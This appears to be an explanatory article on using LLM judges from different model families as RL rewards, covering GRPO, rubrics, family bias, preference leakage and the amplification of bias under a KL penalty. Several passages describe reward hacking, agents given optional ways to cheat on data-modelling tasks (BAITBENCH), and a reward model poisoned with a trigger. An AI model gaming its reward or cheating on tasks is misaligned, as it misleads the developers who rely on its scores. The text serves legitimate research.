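# Using LLM judges from several model families as the reward in RL fine-tuning

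## What is an LLM-judge reward, and why does it usually depend on one judge?

Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning is a late stage of training a language model, after the model has learned to write fluent text. The model, called the policy, answers a large set of prompts, and a scoring procedure gives each answer a number called the reward. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. When a question has a known answer, the procedure can check the model's answer against it. Much of what people ask language models has no answer key, so developers often use a second language model, called the judge, to score the answers. A training run usually has only one judge.

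### One training step

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an RL method that Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024, recurs throughout recent work with judges. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares them with each other. Suppose the policy writes four answers and the judge scores them 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation about 0.14. Each answer's "advantage" is its distance from the mean, in units of the standard deviation:

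$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of answer $i$ and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. The four advantages are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The update then raises the probability of the tokens (words or word fragments) in the first answer, lowers it for those in the fourth, and does not push the middle two in either direction. Implementations usually limit how far one update can go, and some penalize drifting from the starting model.

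The advantages depend only on differences between rewards within the group. A harsher judge that gave 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1 would produce the same advantages, so a judge does no harm by overrating every answer equally, only by overrating some more than others. If the fourth answer, the worst, is in a style the judge favours and this adds 0.3 to its score, the rewards become 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.7. The fourth answer's advantage is now about +0.3, while the second and third answers fall to −0.9 each, so this step moves the policy toward its worst answer and away from two better ones.

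Dividing by the standard deviation also makes tiny gaps count as much as large ones, so scores of 0.61, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.59 would produce the original advantages again. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, drops the division because it gives too much weight to prompts on which rewards hardly vary. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) therefore rates judges partly on how often they give a whole group the same score, as well as on accuracy.

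### Where the number comes from

The most trustworthy source of reward is an exact check. In *Olmo 3*, a program compares the policy's math answer with a reference and returns 1 or 0, test cases check the policy's code, and small functions verify that a reply obeys the constraints in the prompt. None of these checks relies on opinion, although a test suite can be incomplete.

A trained reward model is a language model fine-tuned to output a single score, using preference data that typically consists of pairs of answers in which people marked the better one. Such models need a large number of comparisons. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) say in *Rubrics as Rewards* that they also tend to rely on superficial features such as length, formatting quirks and annotators' biases.

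A prompted judge needs no such training, because it is a general-purpose model given written instructions. In one prompt, from *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge is told to give a whole number from 0 to 9, put faithful execution of the user's instruction first, and treat any answer crafted to win a high score as very poor. Other prompts also supply a reference answer. Experiments can easily confound the type of scorer, trained reward model or prompted judge, with its model family. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) trains the same policy, Qwen3-8B, once against a reward model built on Llama 3.1 and once against Qwen3-8B itself as a prompted judge, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of either factor.

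Few tasks outside mathematics, code and formal constraints can be checked exactly. Open-ended chat, medical explanation, clinical summaries and legal drafting have many acceptable answers and many ways to be partly wrong. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with software that operates a screen, where a changed web page or a completed database transaction gives fairly objective evidence of success. Even in mathematics, an answer key doesn't check the reasoning that led to the answer, so *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) treats judge scores as a complement to exact checks as well as a substitute for them.

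To make a judge's opinion less of a black box, developers often give it a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the weighted share that the answer satisfies:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

In this formula, $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the answer, $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Gunjal and colleagues give essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those for avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. With one criterion of each kind, an answer that meets the essential one and avoids the pitfall but misses the other two earns 1.9 out of 2.9, or about 0.66. An exact check is the special case with a single criterion that a program can decide.

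Their best results came from a looser method, in which the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, this method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over a judge without a rubric. A rubric narrows the judge's discretion but doesn't remove it, because the judge still has to decide whether an answer "explains the risks clearly".

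### What counts as a model family

A model family is roughly a set of models from one developer that share a base model, training data or a post-training recipe. Models may share only some of these, which makes it less clear whether they belong to the same family.

Whether two judges belong to the same family can depend on whether families are defined by developer or by base model. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that the information company Thomson Reuters made by further training Qwen3.5-397B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) from the Chinese company Alibaba. A panel with one Thomson judge and one Qwen judge would therefore have models from two developers with a common ancestor. Models from the same developer may also be less alike than their shared origin suggests. OpenAI makes both the proprietary GPT-4o-mini and the open-weight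 GPT-OSS-20B, and outsiders can only guess how much training data the two have in common.

Shared training data is harder to spot. The Allen Institute trained Olmo 3 from its own base model, so by most definitions it is not a Qwen model. But before the RL stage, the developers used 200,000 prompts to train its reasoning version to prefer answers by Qwen3 32B over answers by the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. They then used Qwen3 32B as the judge for chat. The judge is nominally from a different family, but the policy had already learned to produce the kind of answers that judge prefers, or at least to imitate what makes its answers better than the smaller model's. Training on another family's outputs, or distillation, can make any two families less distinct, so "cross-family" is best treated as a matter of degree.

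### Reward hacking

In RL, a policy learns about quality only through the reward. Reward hacking is a rise in the training reward without a matching rise in the quality it is meant to measure. Researchers who work with trained reward models also call this reward-model overoptimization, and Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied its scaling laws in a 2022 paper. Reward hacking doesn't require the policy to plan or deceive. If a judge mistakenly passes some wrong answers, GRPO reinforces whatever those answers have in common.

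Researchers often suspect that an answer's length misleads the judge. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses GPT-4o to award 1 for a correct factual answer and 0 otherwise, and warns that weaker judges may pass long, wrong answers and so mislead the policy. *MM-ReCoder* (2026), a paper on models that turn pictures of charts into code, reports a milder case of a misleading reward. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model judged a policy built on the same model, the policy's score for overall resemblance rose from 78.6 to 82.6, but its score for low-level detail fell from 84.8 to 81.0. The paper suggests that occasional errors by the small judge may be the cause. With a 72-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the loss of detail nearly vanished, which suggests that it came more from the small judge's limited ability than from its family.

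### Which judges developers use

Training reports from 2025 and 2026 show no settled rule about whether the judge should be a relative of the policy.

| Work | Policy | Judge in training | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) | DeepSeek-V4 specialists | the policy itself | same model |
| *MM-ReCoder* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | same family |
| *Olmo 3* | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 32B | different developer, shared data |
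| Gunjal and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini | different family |
| Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GPT-OSS-20B | different family |

*DeepSeek-V4* ties the judge most closely to the policy by using the same network for both. Its developers use rules and test cases where they can. For everything else, the policy scores answers against rubrics itself, replacing a trained scalar reward model, and RL improves its judging along with its writing. They describe the resulting scores as highly robust and say that the method needs few human annotations. But because the policy and its judge share every parameter, if the model cannot recognise a mistake in its own writing, it will probably also miss that mistake when it grades.

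A judge from a different family than the trained model avoids that problem, but the reward still depends on one judge. Bhattarai and colleagues trained a Llama model from Meta on questions about scientific documents. GPT-OSS-120B wrote the rubrics, and the smaller GPT-OSS-20B graded the answers in both training and testing, with access to the source passage. On held-out questions, the reward rose from 26.1% for the original model to 71.7% after GRPO. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they had no independent measurements of agreement with humans or between judges, and that a held-out score from the same judge family cannot rule out hacking of that judge.

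Some evidence comes from outside the judge. Accuracy rose from 24.2% to 32.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and from 50.1% to 52.9% on the MATH benchmark. These gains are measured by exact scoring, but they are much smaller than the rise in the judge's own score and come from a single run. The starting GPQA score is also about what guessing among four options would give, so part of that improvement may come from answering in the expected format.

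Gunjal and colleagues similarly used OpenAI models to write the training rubrics, supply the training reward and grade the free-form test answers, although physicians wrote the rubrics for that test. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* uses a separate grader for the final test, GPT-OSS-120B, but it belongs to the same family as GPT-OSS-20B, one of the paper's two training judges.

Running time probably explains much of the preference for one judge. Bhattarai and colleagues sample 32 answers to each of 64 prompts at every step, which makes 2,048 calls to the judge, and those calls take up most of the running time. Three judges would require 6,144 calls. GRPO also uses only one number per answer, and with a single judge the developer doesn't have to decide how to combine several scores. Some teams try more than one family, but in separate runs. *QUBRIC* (2026) replaces its usual Qwen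 judge with a Claude judge in a second run, and never combines the two judges' scores for an answer into one reward.

### From one judge to a panel

The idea of combining judges comes from evaluation, where researchers compare finished models. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) proposed using a panel of models from different families instead of a single large judge, usually GPT-4, which was then standard. Earlier work had also used several judges, but this paper emphasized mixed families and small models. Its panel consisted of Command R from Cohere, where the authors worked, Claude 3 Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI. Each model scored answers independently, and the panel combined the scores by vote for right-or-wrong questions and by average for graded ones.

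On three question-answering datasets, the panel agreed with human annotators more than GPT-4 did, as measured by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and reaches 1 when two raters always agree. On Natural Questions, the panel scored 0.763 and GPT-4 scored 0.627. This gap somewhat overstates the panel's advantage, because Haiku alone reached 0.749 and beat the panel on one of the other datasets, and GPT-4 rose to 0.725 when told not to overthink. The difference between the panel's scores and human scores also varied less across the models under test, which is more relevant to family bias. The panel cost seven to eight times less than GPT-4 Turbo, but training runs that already use one small judge would not get that saving.

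Panels have since become common in evaluation. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) averages the scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 on hospital cases, and finds that the three agree so closely that a median would have offered no clear advantage. All three were also consistently stricter than the human experts, so judges from different companies can share a bias. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accepts an answer to a database coding task only when every judge on the committee accepts it.

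RL training is a harder test of the same idea than evaluation, where the answers are fixed before any judge reads them, because the policy changes in response to every score and will drift toward whatever its judges overrate. We don't yet know whether a policy trained against one judge takes on the preferences and blind spots of that judge's family, or whether training with judges from several families would produce improvements that remain when a different judge, an answer key or a person does the grading.

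## Do LLM judges favour answers from their own model family?

Researchers have found three kinds of favouritism in LLM judges that are easy to confuse. A judge with self-preference overrates its own outputs. A judge with family bias overrates the outputs of other models in its family, as when GPT-4o scores an answer by GPT-3.5 Turbo too highly. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) described a third kind, in which a judge overrates models that learned from its outputs, whoever developed them.

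The main bias to worry about depends on the training run. It is self-preference when a policy grades itself, as DeepSeek-V4 does, and family bias when the judge and policy are both Qwen models, as in MM-ReCoder. Olmo 3's reward is open to preference leakage because its policy had already trained on the judge's answers.

### Biased judges or better answers?

A judge may prefer its own family's answers because they are better. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer clinicians' questions and then rank all eight answers. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answer above 99.4% of the competing ones. Some of this preference may reflect quality rather than bias, because the panel as a whole also put Opus first in 69.3% of its rankings.

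*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that, on tasks with known answers, strong models favour themselves mostly because their answers are better. When strong models were wrong, however, they tended to prefer their own answers more often than weaker models did when wrong, most clearly on mathematics and multiple-choice questions. A preference for better answers does no harm in training, so researchers measuring bias have to remove the part of the preference that quality explains.

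### Testing judges where the right answer is known

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, turned two automatically checkable benchmarks into rubrics. One was IFEval, whose prompts contain constraints such as "no commas", and the other was LiveCodeBench, whose unit tests check code. Twelve models wrote answers and judged everyone's. For each judge $J$ and each model $G$, the researchers computed the false-positive rate $O(J,G)$, the share of failed criteria that the judge passed. They then divided the judge's rate on its own answers by its average rate on models from other families, the set $S_J$:

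$$R_{\text{self}}(J)=\frac{O(J,J)}{\frac{1}{|S_J|}\sum_{G\in S_J}O(J,G)}$$

The ratio divides a judge's false-positive rate on its own family's answers by its rate on other families' answers, so a judge that is equally lenient to all families gets a ratio of 1. On IFEval, the twelve ratios ran from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two were statistically distinguishable from 1. On LiveCodeBench, most judges were clearly above 1, and GPT-5 reached 20. Since no false-positive rate can exceed 100%, GPT-5 must have passed at most about 5% of other families' incorrect answers. That low rate is part of why its ratio is so high.

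A strong model's mistakes may also be harder to spot. When Pombal and colleagues compared only answers of similar difficulty, GPT-5's ratio stayed between 7 and 15 in every harder group where it had failures to judge. The ratio for GPT-OSS-120B, another OpenAI model, fell from 6.0 to 1.1 on the hardest answers, which is indistinguishable from no bias. Difficulty therefore explains much of the apparent bias for GPT-OSS-120B but much less of it for GPT-5.

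Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, raise a stronger objection to measurements of self-preference. A judge that cannot solve a problem will often fail to recognise the right solution too, and some of its bad votes will go to its own wrong answer. They replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, kept the competing answer the same, and measured how often the judge voted for the substitute. Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, voted for its own wrong mathematics answers 32.9% of the time, but voted for other models' wrong answers even more often.

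This result undermines many earlier estimates, though the 10.4% figure understates the remaining bias. The original measure counts every vote for the judge's own wrong answer as self-preference, so a judge choosing at random would score 50%. Against the better baseline, the three largest Qwen2.5 judges still favoured their own wrong answers by 13 to 19 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The control also addresses self-preference rather than family bias, and it would subtract part of any family bias if some of the substitute answers came from models in the judge's family.

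### Using human ratings to account for quality

Open-ended answers have no key, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human ratings as the measure of quality. Nine models from the GPT, Claude, Llama and Mistral families answered 596 prompts and scored one another's answers on six dimensions, including helpfulness and faithfulness. Three trained annotators also rated each answer. The researchers then fitted this regression, written here with its indicator terms spelled out:

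$$\tilde S_{idmj}=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_jS_{idm}+\gamma_j\mathbf 1[m=j]+\lambda_{F(j)}\mathbf 1[F(m)=F(j),\,m\neq j]+\eta_d+\epsilon_{idmj}$$

- $\tilde S_{idmj}$ is the score that judge $j$ gives model $m$'s answer to prompt $i$ on dimension $d$, and $S_{idm}$ is the average human score for the same answer.
- $\alpha$ is a common starting level, and $\delta_j$ raises or lowers it for a lenient or harsh judge.
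- $\beta_j$ measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones.
- $\gamma_j$ is self-bias, the bonus a judge adds when the answer is its own.
- $\lambda_{F(j)}$ is family bias, the bonus for an answer by another model in the judge's family $F(j)$.
- $\eta_d$ allows for dimensions on which all judges score higher or lower than people do, and $\epsilon_{idmj}$ is whatever remains.

In the paper's illustration, $\beta$ is 0.8, $\gamma$ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero. If people rate two answers both at 0.5, the judge gives 0.40 to the one another model wrote and 0.65 to its own.

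Spiliopoulou and colleagues found positive self-bias for the GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none for two older Claude models, and negative self-bias for Llama 3 8B, which underrated its own answers, especially on faithfulness. Family bias was positive for GPT and Claude judges and absent for Llama and Mistral. The effects are small in absolute terms, around 0.02 in one comparison, but the judges' average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.0, so a shift of 0.02 could change how strong models rank.

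The pattern held when the researchers controlled for answer length, changed the form of the regression, or replaced the human ratings with scores from unrelated models. The regression's main weakness is that it treats human ratings as the truth. If judges value a style that their family shares but people do not care about, the regression counts that as family bias, and it may do the same with real differences in quality that the annotators missed.

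### Giving the same answer to different judges

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares how different judges rate the same answers, so it doesn't need a separate quality score. The study used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open-weight families: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. Judges from every family compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, which gave 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers, so the experiment separates family bias from self-preference.

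The natural way to analyse such data is to ask whether the Qwen judge supports Qwen answers more than it supports others. It does, by 16.0 percentage points, while the Yi judge appears neutral at −0.4. But Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. Let $P(j,c)$ be the average support that judge family $j$ gives to candidate family $c$. Every comparison hands out one unit of support, so average support is 0.5 for every judge and

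$$P(j,c)=0.5+b_c+\gamma_{jc}$$

where $b_c$ is the candidate's general strength and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the extra support from this particular judge. With four families, comparing candidates under one judge yields $\tfrac{4}{3}(b_f+\gamma_{ff})$ for family $f$, which mixes strength with bias. Comparing judges on one candidate yields $\tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$, and the strength term cancels. Qwen answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and 0.544 on average from the others. Yi answers received 0.497 and 0.421. Both families therefore have the same lift, 7.6 points.

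The lift was 8.4 points for Gemma, 3.4 for Llama and 6.7 overall, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 8.4 for the overall figure. A separate regression estimated the effect on the log-odds of support at 0.270 before controlling for quality, length, style similarity and the families involved, and 0.301 after. On a subset where two human annotators agreed on the better answer, adding their verdict raised the coefficient from 0.370 to 0.382, so human-judged quality did not explain the effect either.

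Awuni and colleagues also measured how predictable each judge found the text, using the average log-probability it assigned to each token in an answer's first 400 characters. The average was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for others, so a typical token was about twice as probable in a same-family answer. When they added this measure to a regression with full controls, the family coefficient fell by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. The family advantage in odds shrank from about 35% to 12% but remained statistically significant. They do not claim that familiarity with the text causes 61% of the family effect, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to judges from the same family.

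The direction of the lift looks solid for these four families, but its size depends a good deal on the design. Judges chose a different winner in 55.4% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, and the analysis scored these reversals as ties. The lift was 21.1 points among the consistent pairs, but these are not a random sample, and Qwen's judgments carry more weight among them. Removing Qwen from the judges cut the overall lift to 3.7 points.

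Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's scores on HealthBench, the set of clinical conversations, with a majority vote of five judges. They reported that Gemma judges overrate Gemma models, particularly the smallest, but when judges are compared on the same answers, only the weakest Gemma judge clearly favoured other Gemma models. After an adjustment for leniency, Gemma 27B overrated Gemma 4B by 4.4 points out of 100, while Qwen 30B overrated it by 4.9. GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points but underrated GPT-OSS-120B by 1.5.

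### Recent models on medical questions

Ansari and colleagues apply the same principle to newer models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight ranked the eight anonymous answers to each of 620 questions. The main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank an answer receives from outside judges minus the rank its own author gives it:

$$D_{jq}=\frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{k\neq j}r_{kqj}-r_{jqj}$$

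Here $r_{kqj}$ is the rank judge $k$ gives model $j$'s answer to question $q$, and $J$ is the number of judges. If the other judges rank an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranks it second, the bias is +2. The average bias was +1.22 places (95% interval 1.18 to 1.26), and every judge favoured its own answers. The bias was about half as large in simulated consultations with patients.

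Judges also ranked their family's two answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. This figure includes each model's ranking of its own answer, so the researchers say it cannot separate family bias from self-preference. Judges do seem to favour the other model in their family, though. If they had shown no such preference, and each judge counts equally, averaging those rankings with the self-rankings would have given a figure of about 0.6.

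Comparing different judges on the same answer shows that their disagreements depend on which model wrote it, but not which judge is right. A model that favours its own answers may be applying the same sound clinical standard when it writes and when it ranks. Physicians had not finished their blinded review of the answers, so that possibility remains open.

### Models trained on a judge's outputs

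Li and colleagues tested whether a judge favours its "students", models that learned from its outputs. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 30,000 prompts. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the same base model on each set of answers, then had the three original models judge the copies against one another. Because the copies started out identical, any difference between them came from the training data.

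The preference leakage score is the percentage by which a student's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeds its average win rate across both teachers, averaged over the two students. If the students are evenly matched on average, a score of 23.6% means that each wins about 62% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 38% when the other's teacher does.

| Relation of judge to the model that wrote the training data | Average leakage score |
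|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Data writer had itself learned from the judge, same prompts | 19.3% |
| Data writer had itself learned from the judge, different prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and series (GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo, for example) | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series (GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo) | 2.8% |

All the scores in this table come from Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, or of models descended from them. They suggest that learning from a judge's outputs, even indirectly, ties a model more closely to that judge than belonging to the same family does. The effect also depends on which teachers the researchers compare. With GPT-4o and Llama, the score was −0.1% for Mistral students and 1.7% for Qwen students, and every large score in the main experiment involved Gemini. Perhaps GPT-4o and Llama favour similar answers, in which case using both as judges would add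 little variety.

### A test that found no clear family bias

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave seven AI agents data-modelling tasks that contained an optional way to cheat. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 judged whether the agent had cheated in each of 1,258 runs. Since the agents also included Claude and GPT models, the researchers could check whether each judge was more lenient toward agents from its own family.

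The Claude judge flagged fewer runs than the GPT judge, by 4.7 percentage points on agents from neither family, 5.6 on Claude agents and 2.2 on the GPT agent. Relative to agents from neither family, the Claude judge's rate minus the GPT judge's changed by −0.82 points on Claude agents (95% interval −4.16 to +2.50) and by +2.51 on the GPT agent (−0.14 to +4.88). These family effects both lean toward leniency for the judge's own family. Neither is distinguishable from zero, but the intervals allow for four or five points of leniency.

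The effect may have been so small because of the task. The judges saw each agent's code and its recomputed score on hidden data, so their decisions depended less on taste than a choice between two essays would. They agreed on 93.6% of runs, and GLM-5.2, a neutral judge from a third family, flagged a similar share of runs to the other judges.

### Why might a judge favour its relatives?

An early proposed explanation for the bias was that judges recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that the better a model could identify its own summaries, the more it favoured them. But the bias does not seem to require explicit recognition. Ansari and colleagues found that showing judges the authors' names slightly reduced it, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. In the leakage experiments, judges did little better than chance, and sometimes worse, at identifying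 their students' answers, even though a small trained classifier told three students apart 82.4% of the time.

The idea that judges favour familiar text fits the likelihood results from Awuni and colleagues, but Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely related to self-recognition and answer length than to perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. None of these studies tested the idea directly by varying predictability while holding quality fixed.

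Some experimental evidence suggests that shared style contributes to this bias. When Li and colleagues had a Qwen model rewrite answers to remove stylistic features while keeping their meaning, the leakage score for the GPT and Gemini pair fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. The score fell to 9.8% when formatting was removed instead, and to 11.2% when characteristic wording was removed. Some of this drop may come from the rewriting itself, which adds some of Qwen's style to every answer.

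These explanations overlap, because models trained on similar post-training data will probably share a style and assign high probability to each other's text. The leakage experiments give the clearest causal evidence that training data contributes, because they changed the data and kept the base model the same. Judges may also inherit values from their base model, which could affect the content they reward as well as the style.

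### How large is the bias?

The measures use different units, so only the patterns are comparable. The first two columns of results concern family bias, and the last two concern self-preference.

| Judge family | Spiliopoulou and colleagues: family bias | Awuni and colleagues: family lift | Pombal and colleagues: self-ratio on HealthBench | Ansari and colleagues: self-preference in places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
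| GPT | positive | not tested | 1.00 and 1.54 | +2.94 and +2.22 |
| Claude | positive | not tested | 0.90 and 0.93 | +0.97 and +0.65 |
| Google (Gemma or Gemini) | not tested | +8.4 points | 1.03 to 1.16 | +1.24 and +0.68 |
| Qwen | not tested | +7.6 points | 0.96 to 1.12 | +0.73 and +0.32 |
| Llama | none found | +3.4 points | 0.71 and 0.80 | not tested |

The evidence of favouritism is strongest for GPT judges and weakest for Llama judges, but no family is consistent enough to justify a fixed correction. A study of feedback on stories, discussed later with the training experiments, also found bias both for and against a judge's own family. Bias tends to be larger where quality is a matter of taste. Li and colleagues found the least leakage on mathematics questions and more on writing, and Pombal and colleagues found more self-preference on criteria about communication than on accuracy.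 The large LiveCodeBench ratios are an exception. A unit test has an objective result, but a judge that only reads the code has to predict it, so the size of the bias may depend on whether the judge can check the answer.

These studies do not yet show that family bias changes a model in RL. They mostly compare answers by different models, and a bonus that a judge adds equally to every answer in a GRPO group cancels out of the advantages. The effect on training depends on how unevenly the favoured features are spread among one policy's own answers, which the bias sizes reported above do not measure. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but they leave testing this to future work.

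The nearest evidence comes from one of the leakage experiments. GPT-4o and Gemini chose between pairs of existing answers, and the researchers trained students on those choices with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from fixed comparisons. The leakage score was 5.2%, compared with 23.6% for students that imitated the teachers' own answers. A judge's choices alone may therefore pass some of its preferences to a student, but the experiment used only one pair of judges and one small student model, and the students never generated new answers for the judges to score during training.

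## How does a judge's preference get into the model it trains?

RL keeps raising the probability of whatever scores higher until something holds it back, so a small preference in the judge can become a large one in the policy. Many training runs restrain the policy with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far its distribution over answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the policy's own starting point. Training then tries to maximize

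$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty.

### The arithmetic of amplification

Exactly one policy maximizes this objective, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

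$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. We can check the result by rewriting the objective as $\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise.

Now suppose a prompt has equally good answers in two styles, A and B, and the judge gives style A an extra $\Delta$. Dividing the formula for A by the formula for B removes $Z$ and leaves the odds:

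$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)}\;e^{\Delta/\beta}$$

If $\Delta$ is 0.1 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the odds of style A rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. A policy that began by using style A 50% of the time ends up at 88%, and one that began at 10% ends up at 45%.

Averaging the judge's scores with those of two judges that have no preference between the styles cuts $\Delta$ to 0.033, and style A's share rises from 50% to only 66%. If all three judges share the preference, averaging leaves $\Delta$ unchanged and the share again reaches 88%. The benefit also depends on $\beta$. The table gives style A's final share from a 50% start.

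| $\beta$ | One of three judges biased | Two of three biased | All three biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 66% | 79% | 88% |
| 0.02 | 84% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.01 | 97% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The two lower values are not extreme. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which uses a judge's verdicts to train image models, sets $\beta$ to 0.01 for generating images and 0.02 for editing them, although the effect of $\beta$ depends on the scale of the reward. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the penalty is weak enough, any advantage in reward outweighs closeness to the starting model. Training with a panel that includes one biased judge then produces almost the same model as training with a single biased judge.

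GRPO can make averaging even less useful because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If the answers in a group differ only in style, a gap of 0.033 in the averaged scores pushes the policy as hard as a gap of 0.1 from the biased judge alone. The two unbiased judges weaken the push only when the answers also differ in quality, because the quality differences then contribute to the standard deviation too.

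The formula describes the policy at the optimum, but real runs usually stop before reaching it. *Behavioral Canaries* (2026) measured the shortfall by adding training examples that taught a reward model to favour a particular kind of response when a document contained a trigger. The reward model's bias was 0.48 on one dataset and 0.53 on another, but the trained policy shifted by only about 0.08 and 0.12, or roughly 17–23% of the bias. This is a reason not to read the 88% as a forecast.

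### Values that reward models inherit

A judge can have preferences before it is trained as a judge. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten leading reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2. They had each model score single words as answers to 54 questions. Half asked for something positive, such as the greatest thing ever, and half asked for the worst.

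The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value. Agency words, such as "freedom" and "success", concern individual goals, while communion words, such as "love" and "family", concern relationships. Christian and colleagues compared the words' ranks rather than their raw scores because reward models use different scales.

On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the question about the worst thing, so familiarity with the words does not by itself explain the rankings. The differences were medium-sized, with a Cohen's d (the gap between two averages in standard deviations) of 0.40 to 0.43.

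The Gemma-based and Llama-based models also differed in their highest-scoring words, which matter most in RL. In a search of the models' shared vocabulary, the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included an average of five about communion and none about agency. The Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion tokens and 2.33 agency tokens, so they also favoured communion among their top tokens, but less strongly.

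To find the source of the difference, Christian and colleagues then measured the log-probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B assign to the same words as answers. They found the same split in both the instruction-tuned and pretrained versions, so it existed before anyone trained these models on preferences.

A second test used the amplification formula in reverse. Given two models $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, one can treat the second as the result of running RL on the first, with the reward

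$$r_{1\to2}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt. The difference between any two language models is thus itself a kind of reward model. The raw ratio can be huge for tokens that neither model would ever write, so the researchers weighted the log-ratio by the two models' average probability for the token. With Gemma 2 2B as the start and Llama 3.2 3B as the end, the highest-scoring token for the greatest thing ever was "Freedom", and "Love" was second from the bottom, above only a formatting mark. "Freedom" beat "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of various sizes, and the gap generally grew with size.

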